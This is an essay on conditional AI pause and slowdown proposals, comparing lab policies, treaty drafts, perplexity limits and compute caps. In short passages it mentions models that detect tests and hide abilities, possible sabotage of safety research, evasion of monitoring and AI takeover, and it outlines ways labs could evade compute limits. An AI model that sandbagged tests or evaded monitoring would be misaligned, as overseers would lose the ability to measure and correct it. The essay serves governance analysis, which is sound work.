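Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

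Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause alone. The policy now separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

What Anthropic recommends for developers differs greatly from what it plans to do itself at the highest threshold, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it wouldn't make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all its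 critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that an outside expert reviews, but it doesn't guarantee how safe the result would be.

A third set of promises, the "competitor-contingent commitments", connects the two lists. In them, Anthropic commits to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This turned its promise to pause into a conditional offer about four months before the offer of June 2026. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

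The company gave its usual reason, that if one developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. It added that the careful developer would then lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But the employee concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even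 if others did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

A warning of this kind protects the company from the charge of lying, but it also means rivals never had a promise they could rely on. If a developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do, the developer should put that condition in the trigger, where rivals can see how to meet it.

### When a rival's conduct loosens the rules

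OpenAI put such a condition in its own if-then policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

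Both companies thus made their safeguards depend on their rivals, with Anthropic promising to do more if the others were careful and OpenAI allowing itself to do less if one of them was careless. OpenAI's condition is much easier to meet. Suppose a developer has five relevant rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping to a given standard. The chance that all five do so is 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one falls short. With ten rivals, that chance rises to 65 percent.

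A clause like OpenAI's therefore lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. Suppose every lab's safeguards score 8 out of 10 until one lab releases a model with safeguards that score 4. If all the other labs had OpenAI's clause, they would have to stay above 4, but each could drop to just above it.

The right to loosen is also useful, because a lab will join a pause more readily if it may resume when a partner cheats, and the prospect that everyone will resume discourages cheating. An agreement could keep this benefit by letting members resume only after another member's breach is verified, and only while the breach lasts. If an outsider releases a risky model, members could meet urgently instead of being exempted automatically.

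### How one failed test could stop several labs

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposed that one developer's test result should start a pause for all developers. If lab A's newest model fails a safety test because it can find and exploit flaws in software, lab A stops training that model and any similar ones, holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.

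A then notifies labs B, C and D, directly or through an auditor or regulator, and they pause their own similar models in the same ways. During the pause, A isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. The labs resume once they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold higher than the danger threshold that started the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

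They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How the other labs find out | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Published results | Nobody; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
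| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer notifies them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor notifies them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor, under a legal duty | The regulator notifies them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to start but the least reliable. A pausing agreement binds its signers, but a developer can choose to accept the penalty and keep developing. They find a mutual auditor especially promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone and have enough access to notice some violations. But developers might not want to give a single auditor that much power. If each developer hired its own auditor instead, a developer that was behind might even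 welcome a failed test, since the pause would give it a chance to catch up.

The scheme also depends heavily on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett don't define the term, though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. Too narrow a definition would let lab B continue with a model that will have the same dangerous skill in a month, while too broad a definition would make one failure stop the whole field. For labs only a few months apart, it might be better to compare abilities directly and pause every model that performs at least as well as the failed one on a common set of tests.

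If one failed test pauses every lab, each lab must also stop for the others' false alarms. Suppose four labs each test four safe models a year, and the test wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 56 percent. Requiring a second independent test to confirm the failure cuts this to 4 percent. But if each test catches a truly dangerous model 90 percent of the time, requiring both to fail it lowers the chance of catching it to 81 percent. An agreement could avoid much of this trade-off by starting a short pause after one failure and continuing it only if the second test confirms the result.

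OpenAI went through the early steps alone in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The company judged that a suitably equipped Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The finding required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the company also paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month, and described this as "a real competitive cost to OpenAI." Under coordinated pausing, rivals with models of similar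 ability would have had to stop too, which would have reduced OpenAI's disadvantage.

### When safety institutes make the finding

Governments, instead of companies, could decide when to pause development. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises such a plan, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would audit models above a threshold of computing power at intervals during development, with at least partial access to the models' inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and according to the summary, it must include the United States and China to be effective.

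The proposed treaty puts more of the burden of proof on developers than Alaga and Schuett's scheme does. Under their scheme, a lab may continue until a model fails a test, whereas the treaty would require the lab to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable. But the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is *un*acceptable. An institute could easily be unconvinced that a model is safe but unable to establish that it is dangerous. A draft should specify what happens in this case, because it may be the most common one.

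The agreement should also settle what happens when institutes disagree. If any institute could stop any model, a Chinese institute could halt an American lab, or an American institute a Chinese one, and each government would suspect the other of abusing the power. But letting only the developer's home institute stop a model would leave each government judging its own companies. One compromise would let any institute start a pause of, say, 30 days, that would then end unless most institutes voted to extend it.

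### What ends a pause, and who decides

A pause can end when developers have shown that it is safe to continue, or when a fixed period has passed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is closer to the first approach. It recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs.) Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such rigour is hard to achieve for AI.

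InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Because this rule is based on time, anyone can check whether 90 days have passed, and a developer knows in advance how much it is giving up. The objection is that without exit criteria, nobody has to learn or fix anything before the pause ends, so developers may restart with the same model and the same risks.

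A pause of fixed length can be useful because it gives researchers more time, but it gives developers no reason to use that time well. A rule that ends the pause only when there is evidence that a safety standard has been met does give them a reason, because better safety work lets them restart sooner. However, nobody may know how to meet the standard, and the pause would then become a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but developers who feared one would be less likely to sign.

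The two rules can be combined. For example, a pause could last 90 days, during which the developers must answer a list of questions. A panel of five outside experts would then judge the answers, and three votes could extend the pause by another 60 days. If the panel could not reach a decision, the pause would end. A more cautious version would continue the pause unless three experts voted to lift it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the choice of default may matter more than the wording of the standard.

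Who judges the evidence matters as much. If each developer decides for itself, the one most eager to resume restarts the race. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers whose models did not fail will want to resume first. If the developers vote, those behind may prolong the pause to slow the leader. An auditor has no model of its own to promote but may depend on the developers for fees and access. A regulator is more independent and can compel developers to stop, but it answers to politicians who may want their country's companies to win.

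Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that independent bodies could do this through voluntary arrangements until governments do. A developer that takes this view could name an acceptable adjudicator before any pause begins, when it does not yet know whether the first ruling will go against it.

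### How capability triggers fail

A test can become too easy to show how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

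Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It could do this alone, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A shared pause would face the same problem, since a lab will be reluctant to stop just because a rival's model might be dangerous. One solution is to change the trigger once a test becomes too easy. The labs could agree to treat any model that passes the quick tests as dangerous until slower studies show otherwise.

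Also, a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse on a dangerous task than it could. In version 3.0, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to rule out sabotage by its models, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also warns that AI systems might do much of the research behind their own risk assessments. Repeating a test helps little if the model hides the same ability each time, but testers can train the model briefly on the task to see whether the ability emerges.

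Developers who test their own models can get the result they want without lying. They can try only a few ways of prompting the model, or stop testing once it scores below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The usual remedy is to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI announced assessments with four evaluation groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

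Finally, a developer may redraw a threshold as its models come near it. Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined in 2023, then restructured the policy before reaching them. It said it could have defined safeguards for those levels that were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as Astra approached the Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Although the timing looks suspicious, OpenAI was not simply relaxing its rules, because it was also adding monitoring that increased its use of computing power by about 20 percent.

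Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, because the science of testing is young. A shared agreement could allow changes while removing most of the temptation to loosen a limit for a model that is close to reaching it. Changes could require the other signers' consent and apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. A lab whose model scored 78 against a limit of 80 could then argue for a limit of 90, but could not use the new limit for that model.

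### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what to measure

An if-then commitment covers only the dangers that people have thought to test for. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a more general measure, based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

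OpenAI measures this loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to become more aware of being in tests, and current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well.

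He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written chain of reasoning. The proposal includes a trigger and an exit condition, which makes it more complete than most of the 2026 offers. He leaves the number for the first limit to an industry standard.

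Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which are summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by altering their training or the evaluation format, and a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

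His figures for four OpenAI models support the point about reinforcement learning. The last column is Anthropic's own index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

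Comparing companies is even harder. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one lab's model divides a page into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, for a total of 900. If another lab's model predicts the page equally well but divides it into 1,300 tokens, its loss is only 0.69 per token. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's window while the first still appeared far from it. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to resist a per-token limit, although Kaplan's argument about reinforcement learning would hold even without that motive.

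This problem looks solvable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the companies, and the third party could report loss per character instead of per token. They worry more about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones unless they could inspect the training methods and data.

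They also worry about overhang, the progress that developers build up but do not use during a pause. A lab could keep improving its training methods while it stayed below the limit, then advance very quickly once the limit rose. In their view, overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They also find it plausible that further training could turn current pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher without crossing the limit. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and would support it more strongly if it also restricted unused progress.

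Kaplan proposes measuring a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants to "avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and the last two measures track that danger more directly than loss does. But they are harder to reduce to a number that would trigger a pause at every lab on the same day.

The companies also differ on when to slow down. Pachocki would let developers continue to an agreed limit and then hold them there until they reached the milestone. Amodei's waiting period would slow every new generation of models but set no level at which development must stop. A lab that adopted only the waiting period could pass through the 0.70–0.68 window after a delay of a few months without improving how it monitors its models.

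A single agreement could require developers to wait before using each frontier model to help build the next, and to stop development if either a model's loss on a shared dataset or its test score after reinforcement learning crossed a limit. GPT-4.5 would have triggered a loss limit of 0.89, and o3 would have triggered a test score limit of 145. Using two measures would produce more false alarms than using one, but it would leave developers fewer ways to evade the limits.

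They may not have long to agree on the numbers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take roughly three years at the earlier rate but only five or six months at the later one. At the later rate, a standard that took a year to negotiate would arrive after the capabilities he wants it to catch.

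## Triggers based on computing power

A capability test can only be run on a model that already exists, and developers can dispute the result. Computing power, or compute, is easier to agree on because it can be counted. Training a model takes a certain number of simple arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a developer can work out the total before training starts. For example, suppose a lab plans to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, each at 40 percent of its top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. The lab will use about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An agreement can therefore forbid the run before anyone has built the model.

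Few organisations have enough compute to train frontier models. Training one takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a limit. Most of those chips are in the United States, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. A high threshold also exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

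But compute is only a rough guide to danger. The Institute for Law & AI recommends using a compute threshold to select models for further scrutiny, and current laws mostly do this. The European Union requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California requires transparency from developers that train with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. A pause agreement would use a threshold to stop work, so setting it at the wrong level would do more harm.

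An agreement can limit the operations in one training run, the chips in one place, or the share of a company's compute that goes into improving capabilities. Limits on runs and chips suit a treaty that aims to end large-scale training. A limit on the share suits companies that want to stay in business while slowing their research.

### Limits on training runs

Miotti (2023) drafted an early treaty of this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The MIRI draft, which came two years later, bans new training above the same number of operations.

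| | Miotti's treaty, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Banned** | Models above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | New training above 10<sup>24</sup>; further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> |
| **Allowed with conditions** | 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, with safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>, with approval and monitoring |
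| **Free of these rules** | Below 10<sup>21</sup> | Below 10<sup>22</sup> |
| **Existing models above the limit** | Banned | Still usable |

The difference in the last row makes Miotti's 2023 treaty much stricter than the MIRI draft. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Miotti's treaty would require states to prohibit even possessing such models. It also bans human-level AI however little compute it takes, in case the compute limit turns out to be too high.

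Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

A limit on training also misses some of the ways models improve. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that a shift towards inference scaling may be undermining the assumptions behind training thresholds. Inference means running a finished model, and a model that uses more compute on each answer can solve harder problems without more training. Reinforcement learning does count as training, and the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for existing models covers it. But if that limit applies to each run separately, a developer could train a model further in ten successive runs of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> and add nine times the permitted amount. An agreement should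 therefore count all the training that went into a model, including the training of any model it was built from.

Compute structuring means splitting up work to stay below a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, proposes a way for cloud providers to detect it. That would help with developers who rent their chips, but a company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to notice what it is doing.

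### Limits on clusters of chips

The MIRI draft also requires owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. An unregistered cluster at that limit, running constantly at top speed, would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold for a banned run. It could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, so registration does much less to enforce the rule that medium-sized runs need approval.

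Developers could most obviously get around a cluster limit through distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places train one model over the internet. Running at half their top speed, 25 clusters of 16 chips each could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in two months if connecting them didn't slow them down. The draft already counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that a rule can forbid something without being enforceable. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

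MIRI reviewed the research on distributed training, simulated networks larger than anyone has tried, and then added a second limit. Owners must now also register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but runs at about a third of the speed, so an unregistered cluster could contain about 50 A100s under the original limit, compared with 16 now. By MIRI's estimate, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them could report it.

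### The AI Futures Project's four options

Much AI research consists of experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only the large runs would therefore let unused methods accumulate. If methods became three times as efficient each year during a two-year ban, the first run afterwards would get nine times as much out of the same chips. Other countries could also steal the unused methods. To address this, the MIRI draft would outlaw some kinds of research, while the AI Futures Project would take away most of the compute the research needs.

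In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing American companies.

| Option | Example | What auditors must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | All compute goes to serving customers | That no other work is running |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | How much compute each use gets |
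| Older models only for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models are doing AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | Less than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month | How dangerous the company's work is |

The pause is the easiest to enforce, but the project describes it as a stopgap. The minimum shares would leave at most 5 percent of compute for everything else, including capabilities research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety, because a company that used this compute to improve capabilities would be giving the results to its rivals.

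The project considers the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because a company could move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. But estimates of risk are subjective, and a government could abuse or botch them. The example ceiling of 1 percent a month is also less strict than it sounds, since it allows a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

### Capping the share spent on capabilities

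The project's November plan, set out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is more detailed and starts with disclosure. A company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. It converts usage on the different chips into a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. Larsen and Dean suggest that the company publish the totals about every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

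Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company moves compute away from capabilities research. The plan gives the following shares of a company's compute as an example.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
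| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities work as safety work, but some useful safety research would have to compete for the capped share.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent, slightly stricter than their example, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it started in January 2027. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international treaty. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

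### Would less compute slow research that much?

The estimate of a year assumes that companies obey the cap and that research slows a lot when it loses compute. A simple model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) helps to test the second assumption. It treats the speed of software progress as proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where labour includes the work of both people and AI systems.

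Cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent leaves a company with 23 percent of its former research compute. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about 51 percent of its former speed. The company could return to full speed if its labour became 3.4 times as productive, which better AI models might achieve. But AIs that do research also run on chips, and the plan counts those chips towards the cap. If AIs did all the work and the cap cut their labour in the same proportion as research compute, progress would fall to 23 percent of its former speed. The cap should therefore slow research more as AIs take over more of it, until they improve enough to make up for their smaller numbers.

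The evidence from 2026 for restricting compute is mixed. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company probably also gave its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half, which strengthens the case for restricting compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from METR's work that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of compute holding it back, which rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. If it doesn't, the cap would gain less than a year.

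Even so, the cap looks stronger than the waiting period that Amodei has proposed for new models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This estimate is only roughly comparable with the cap's one-year delay because the two have different end points, and both come from people who sympathise with slowing down.

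An agreement could combine a cap on computing power for AI R&D with a waiting period before deployment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted on LessWrong, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately while the waiting period has more lasting benefits. They also think the choice is close enough that people should push for whichever is more feasible.

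### Who pays for a cap

A cap on the percentage of compute used for capabilities would affect companies differently. A company that uses 66 percent of its compute on capabilities and has customers waiting for more could sell most of what it gives up. A newer rival that uses 90 percent would have to give up a larger share of its compute and might have nobody to sell it to. That rival may refuse to join unless it gets a higher cap for the first few months.

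Larsen and Dean's plan raises customers' share of compute from about a fifth to about half. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking compute from customers instead. In his economic model, a lab divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and a regulator limits how much service customers lose. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the risk under the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research.

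If Gan is right, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research, and the company needn't slow down much to get it. But his regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed, which may rule out the long slowdown that Larsen and Dean want. The result also depends on whether safety research can use the extra compute well. Someone who thinks researchers need years to understand the problem, however many chips they have, would still prefer to cut capabilities research.

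The American advantage in compute makes a cap less risky for the United States than a complete stop. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If American companies used 15 percent of theirs on capabilities and Chinese companies used 66 percent, the Americans would have about twice as much capabilities compute, 1.35 units compared with 0.66. But if four American companies divided their compute equally and worked separately, each would have only 0.34 units, and China would be ahead if it pooled its compute in one project, a possibility that Parrack considers.

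### When a cap should start

A cap on capabilities research can take effect on a fixed date or only after a sign of danger. Lifland gives the example of an unconditional 10 percent cap lasting through the period of rapid progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers an if-then version. Officials would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff into other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications.

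According to Lifland, Amodei is less enthusiastic about caps than the AI Futures Project is. He would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. His approach would not slow companies while their models were safe, but it depends on tests that can miss dangers. A cap applies even when the tests are wrong, but it slows work that may be harmless. Companies that disagree about the danger could agree to disclose their compute use to auditors now and to accept a cap once models cross a capability threshold. The auditors would then already know how each company was using its compute when the cap took effect.

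### Research disguised as customer service

A cap gives companies a reason to disguise capabilities research as something else, most simply as customer use. A company's researchers could open ordinary customer accounts, or work through a friendly start-up, and have the public version of the model design experiments. In the example above, customers receive about half of the compute after the cap. If a tenth of that were disguised research, capabilities research would actually use 25 percent of the compute instead of 20.

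A company could also do the research on a rival's public model or on rented chips that its own logs don't cover. Larsen and Dean worry most about this outside compute and about research being misclassified. Both can happen without an outright lie; for instance, a manager who is short of compute may honestly come to see a doubtful project as safety research.

They propose that companies explicitly deny both practices in their disclosures, through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Members of an agreement could allow for this by setting the cap below the level they want.

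### How better methods erode a limit

A fixed limit on operations becomes weaker as researchers learn to do more with each operation. Effective compute measures this by counting the operations a developer would have needed for the same result with the old methods. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a limit of *C* operations permits *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> effective operations after *t* years.

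If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit will permit ten times the effective compute after about 2.1 years (solving 3<sup>*t*</sup> = 10). A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would then allow models as capable as those that originally needed 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could legally match DeepSeek-R1, which used four times the limit, after 15 months.

The limit on clusters weakens at the same rate. An unregistered cluster that once needed two years to train a model at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

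Three times a year is a cautious figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated about 3.5 times, based partly on how training compute affected the length of the tasks that two families of models could complete. At that rate, a limit would permit ten times the effective compute after 1.8 years, or after one year if AI researchers raised the rate to ten times a year.

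Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, after the estimate of 3.5 times was made. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so methods aren't necessarily improving seven times faster.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at almost the same time. If so, the rapid fall may not last, but it would be a real example of the overhang that Lifland warns about. Under either explanation, a limit that allowed only for the average rate of 2022 to 2025 would have been too loose for 2026.

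### Lowering the limit over time

An agreement would have to divide its limit by three every year to offset a threefold annual improvement in methods. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would fall to about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year and 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two. After just over four years it would reach 10<sup>22</sup>, the level below which the MIRI draft lets anyone train a model without asking permission. The limit would then start to affect universities and small companies, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

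Restricting research as well as training runs postpones this problem. If research restrictions reduced the annual improvement from 3 times to about 1.7 times, the effective compute permitted under a fixed limit would take 4.2 years to grow tenfold, instead of 2.1. The MIRI draft restricts research by law, and a cap on capabilities compute would do so indirectly.

Members also have to decide how to lower the limit. Miotti expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, and would have members meet at least once a year to review the limit. But a country that wants a looser limit would only have to block agreement and wait. The limit could instead fall automatically each year unless members voted to keep it unchanged, which would favor those that want a strict limit.

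A schedule can still be wrong about how fast methods will improve. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments measure the capabilities of frontier models and use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. If models improved faster than planned, companies would have to move more compute out of research.

Capping the percentage of compute spent on capabilities has another weakness, which is that total compute keeps growing. A company that cut its capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent while doubling its compute every year would be back to its original amount of capabilities compute in just over two years. To hold the amount steady after the cut, it would have to halve the share every year, to 7.5 percent and then 3.75. Setting the cap in chip-hours would avoid this problem. But new data centres would then not increase the compute a company could use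 for capabilities research, so companies that have just paid for them would probably resist.

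## Checking that the others have really slowed down

Rivals can hold a company to its conditional offer only if they can show that they have met the condition. If OpenAI and Google merely announced that they had stopped training frontier models, Anthropic could continue training its own without breaking its June offer.

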